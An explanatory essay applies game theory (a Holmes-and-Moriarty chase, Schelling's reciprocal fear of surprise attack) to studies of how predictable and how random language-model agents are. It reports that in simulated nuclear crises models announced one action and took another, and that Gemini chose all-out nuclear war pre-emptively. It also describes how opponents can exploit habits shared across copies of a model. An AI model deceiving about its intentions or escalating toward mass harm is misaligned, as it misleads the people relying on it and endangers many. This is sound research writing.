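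In the game, the tool helped only when the models chose to use it. Gemma drew a number in 98 per cent of its decisions when *k* was 2, but in only 7 per cent when it was 4 or 8. Gemini always drew one when *k* was 2, but only 38 per cent of the time when it was 8. Drawing a number didn't reduce their earnings, so a charge for randomising, as in Halpern and Pass's machine games, can't explain this. Several models randomised when neither option was especially attractive and did so less often when one prize grew, although an evader had as much to gain as before from guessing the matcher's choice.

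Foster estimated the opponent's gains by splitting the replies to each prompt into two halves, finding the opponent's best choice against one half and scoring it against the other. For Haiku and Luna with the tool, he couldn't distinguish the gain from zero, but the data are also compatible with gains of up to 14 per cent against Haiku and 18 per cent against Luna for an opponent who knew that model's exact odds.

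Showing the models their past choices didn't make them unpredictable either. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of the earlier ones. When the two options were equally likely, five of the six models switched options 80 to 99 per cent of the time. O'Neill's card players and the servers at Wimbledon also switched too often, but far less regularly. Shannon's mind-reading machine, which looked for habits of repeating and switching, would have beaten these models easily.

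When one option had a probability of one third, the number of times Gemma and Qwen chose it varied less between sequences than it would with independent draws. Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, where independent draws would have produced exactly three in about 12. Yang and Zhang found a similar tendency when they asked for ten answers in one reply. When "1" was assigned a probability of 15 per cent, most replies contained exactly one "1".

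Holmes becomes easier to predict if he follows a quota. Suppose he goes to Dover exactly four times in every ten chases, in an order Moriarty can't foresee. The frequency is right, but Moriarty can work out how many Dover visits remain and adjust his choice as the series goes on. By the tenth chase, he knows Holmes's station for certain. If he makes the best choice each time, he averages about 59 points per chase instead of 40.

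### How far the models second-guess

Yang and Zhang also disguised a contest like the chase as a business decision. A new company chooses between a luxury product and an affordable one, and a dominant rival wants to match its choice. The company earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both choose the same. By choosing luxury with probability 0.6, it can secure an average of $6 million whatever the rival does.

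One reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled its steps as levels. At level 1 the company wants the $15 million, so it chooses affordable. At level 2 the rival foresees this and chooses affordable too. At level 3 the company foresees that and switches to luxury. The reply ended there, at the same step as Holmes's reasoning when he got off at Canterbury, and confidently predicted $10 million for the company. A rival who thought one step further would choose luxury and leave the company with nothing.

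In Foster's data, Gemini's reasoning stopped at different levels depending on its role. As matcher, Gemini usually judged that the evader would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, which fits level 1. As evader, it expected the matcher to go for the large prize and chose Right, which fits level 2. These two beliefs are inconsistent. When *k* was 8 and the base prize was $10, a Gemini matcher playing against a Gemini evader would earn $10 from Top and $20 from Bottom, yet it chose Top 98.9 per cent of the time.

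Foster's players met once and learned nothing about each other, so his experiment can't show whether models adjust to an opponent's depth. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) had five models repeatedly play a game based on a Chinese story about horse racing. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both players race an unused horse, and the player with the faster horse earns a point. If the speeds are equal, they split the point. A player who always picks at random from his remaining horses breaks even on average against any opponent. Yang gave each model a private random suggestion every round, so it didn't have to generate randomness itself.

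The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, kept to fixed plans whatever the prompt. Doubao kept sending out its fastest horse early. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used fixed strategies to beat the weaker ones but moved towards random play against one another. They followed the suggestions most when the prompt stated that random play was an equilibrium.

This is some evidence, though not strong, that models adapt to an opponent. Each pair played only ten tournaments, and the prompt that produced the most random play revealed the answer. Yang's measure counted a choice as random only if it matched the suggestion, so a model that randomised in another way would have seemed to have a plan. Most importantly, a model can beat an opponent who always leads with his fastest horse by noticing the habit, without judging how many steps ahead he is thinking.

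### Many agents built on one model

When thousands of people hand decisions to the same model, anyone who has played against one of these agents has learned something about all of them, whereas a person's habits are known mostly to that person's past opponents. Foster measured how often two copies of a model made the same choice given the same prompt. As matchers with *k* at 8, two copies of Haiku agreed 90 per cent of the time without the random-number tool and 52 per cent with it. Two copies of Gemma agreed 98 per cent of the time even with the tool, because they hardly used it.

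Suppose a thousand Holmeses let the same model choose their station, and it chooses Canterbury 98 per cent of the time. A Moriarty who has watched a few of them will wait there and average 97 points, and a thousand such Moriartys would catch about 980 Holmeses. If both sides drew lots with von Neumann's odds instead, about 480 would be caught. The shared habit puts each Holmes at greater risk than a private one would, because his opponent can learn it from other people's journeys.

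Meulemans and colleagues point out that agents that are not copies of each other can still be alike, either because they share a base model or because they arrived separately at similar solutions to similar tasks. Foster's six models come from five companies, and at the highest prize all of them chose Top at least 95 per cent of the time. An opponent could have learned this habit from one company's model and used it against another's. An agent can also predict its rival by considering what it would do in the rival's situation, which works better the more alike they are. This gives it an advantage only until the rival thinks of doing the same.

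### Forecasts in simulated crises

Agents in a real conflict would have more than two choices and would meet more than once. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models from 2025 play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and recorded what each expected the other to do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Every turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and the rival's character.
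2. It forecast the rival's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It announced an intention, which the rival would see, and chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models picked actions from 30 verbal descriptions. For analysis, Payne converted these into points: 80 for major conventional operations, 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

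| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Average of actual minus forecast | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | −55 | 8% |

The models' average errors of 85 to 149 points are large compared with their average actions, which were between 78 and 200 points, although Payne calls the models generally accurate. A range of 50 points is also generous at the bottom of the scale, where it can cover several different actions. Payne's appendix gives the average errors for the whole tournament, while his main text ties them to games without a deadline.

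The forecasts were worst near deadlines. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it won six of eight. In one of these, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won. In another, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

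Each forecast assumed that restraint would continue into a turn where the reasons for it had gone. This resembles the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when nobody can punish a betrayal afterwards. Kalai and Lehrer's condition would also lead one to expect the error, because a player who gives no weight to "restrained until the end, then ruthless" can't learn that strategy from earlier turns that look the same as ordinary restraint. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects.

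The models rarely de-escalated, even when they could predict a rival. In 21 games, no model used any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, a category that included threats and alerts, the other lowered its own level only a quarter of the time. Each model also played itself once, and these games showed that similarity between opponents doesn't determine the outcome. Claude against Claude ended after seven turns, with nuclear weapons in use by the fourth, while GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted the full 40 turns without either side winning outright.

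### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In Doyle's story, Moriarty visits Holmes in Baker Street before the chase. When Moriarty puts his hand in his pocket, Holmes raises a pistol from the table, but Moriarty only takes out a notebook. Probably neither man wants a gunfight, but each has a reason to shoot if he thinks the other is about to shoot or fears being shot.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the American economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of fear between nuclear powers. He asked whether a small initial probability of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side feared what the other feared, even if both sides were rational and understood their predicament. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

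Some illustrative payoffs show how this differs from the chase. If both men hold their fire, each gets 0. If only one shoots, he gets −20 for the trouble it brings him and the other gets −100. If both shoot, each gets −60. Each man does best to hold his fire if the other does, and both prefer that outcome to any other. But shooting is the better choice for either man once the probability that the other will shoot is above one third.

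Here each further step of prediction reinforces the last one, whereas in the chase it reverses it. Suppose that one man in ten would shoot regardless of what he expected, and that the rest differ in how much danger they will tolerate, so that each percentage point of fear makes another 0.6 per cent of men shoot. Holmes might first put the danger at 10 per cent. If Moriarty feels the same fear, the danger is 16 per cent, and if he allows for that too, it is 19.6 per cent. The figure levels off at 25 per cent, because a fear of 25 per cent makes exactly 25 per cent of men shoot. If each point of fear made another 0.9 per cent shoot, the figure would rise to 100 per cent.

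The regress therefore ends at a fixed point that neither man wants. When the danger is 25 per cent, both men hold their fire only 56 per cent of the time, although in 81 per cent of pairs neither man would shoot without provocation.

Better prediction would help in those cases. If each man could tell whether the other would shoot no matter what, and each knew that the other could tell, every peaceful pair could hold their fire. It isn't enough for Holmes alone to see that Moriarty is peaceful, because Moriarty may still fear Holmes.

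Prediction doesn't help if both men already expect to be shot at, because each then shoots and is right about the other. It also doesn't help if attacking is the better choice even against someone who holds back. If a man who shot first got 20 instead of −20, he would do best to shoot whatever he expected, and if he could reliably predict the other's restraint, he would only learn that shooting was safe. Payne found something like this in the games without deadlines, where opponents escalated because they trusted GPT-5.2 not to respond in kind.

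Changing the payoffs can work even when prediction fails. If Holmes could take cover, so that he lost 50 instead of 100 when shot at while holding his fire, he would do better to hold his fire however frightened he was. The nuclear equivalent is a force that can survive a first strike and still retaliate. *Air Force Magazine* printed Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in 1960 with an introduction that quoted a call for forces that don't have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory".

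This can reverse the usual case for disarmament, as Schelling illustrated in his book with a limit on missiles. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is fired at. A surprise attack then leaves the victim about 10 missiles to retaliate with if each side has 20, but about 100 if each side has 200. If deterrence requires 50 surviving missiles, the lower limit makes a surprise attack more tempting.

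One of Payne's scenarios put the models in this position by warning them that the enemy might be about to launch a nuclear attack. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini reasoned that the "window for preemptive action is closing" and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. It did not do so against Claude, which noted that the intelligence was uncertain and that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones. Claude took no hostile action on the first turn, and Gemini then reduced its own escalation level, which is how the multiplier should work in reverse. Claude used the lull to build up an advantage and won. These are single games, but they suggest that a model's response to such a warning depends partly on its opponent.

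### Ignorance and deliberate uncertainty

Some of the forecasting errors in these experiments involved patterns that a better forecaster could have found, so they should shrink as models improve. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals by an average of 43 points, and it could have removed that bias by adding 43 to every forecast. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its actions below 200 points, but went further than announced in 70 per cent of those between 200 and 500. Its rivals had a record of this and didn't adjust.

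A draw from the urn leaves no such pattern. Under von Neumann's solution, Holmes gets off at Canterbury 60 per cent of the time, so the best possible forecaster names Canterbury every time and is wrong in 40 per cent of chases. More intelligence or a longer record would not improve the forecast. Foster's results show how an agent can go from predictable to unpredictable. An opponent could gain about 26 per cent by exploiting Haiku's habits when it lacked the random-number tool, but Foster detected no such gain when it had the tool. More capable agents may therefore become harder to predict even as they get better at predicting others.

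Intending to mislead isn't enough to produce this kind of uncertainty. Claude's broken announcements look deliberate, but they followed a rule. A model can also be unpredictable without intending to be. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis simulation, or running it again unchanged, altered the models' decisions. Knowing the exact wording would remove some of a rival's uncertainty. He still couldn't predict a particular run, but he could run the model many times to estimate the odds of each decision, then exploit them if they were uneven.

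In Payne's games, Gemini referred to unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won four of its 12 games against other models, fewer than either rival. Some of this may have come from the role, because the briefing had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Unpredictability alone is a poor goal even in the chase. Nobody can predict a fair coin, but Moriarty averages only 25 if he decides by tossing one and Holmes knows it.

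In Baker Street, this kind of uncertainty would endanger whoever created it. If Holmes decided at random whether to shoot, with a probability of shooting above one third, Moriarty's best reply would be to shoot first. Holmes is safer there if Moriarty can predict that he won't shoot, provided that Moriarty gains nothing by shooting him in that case.
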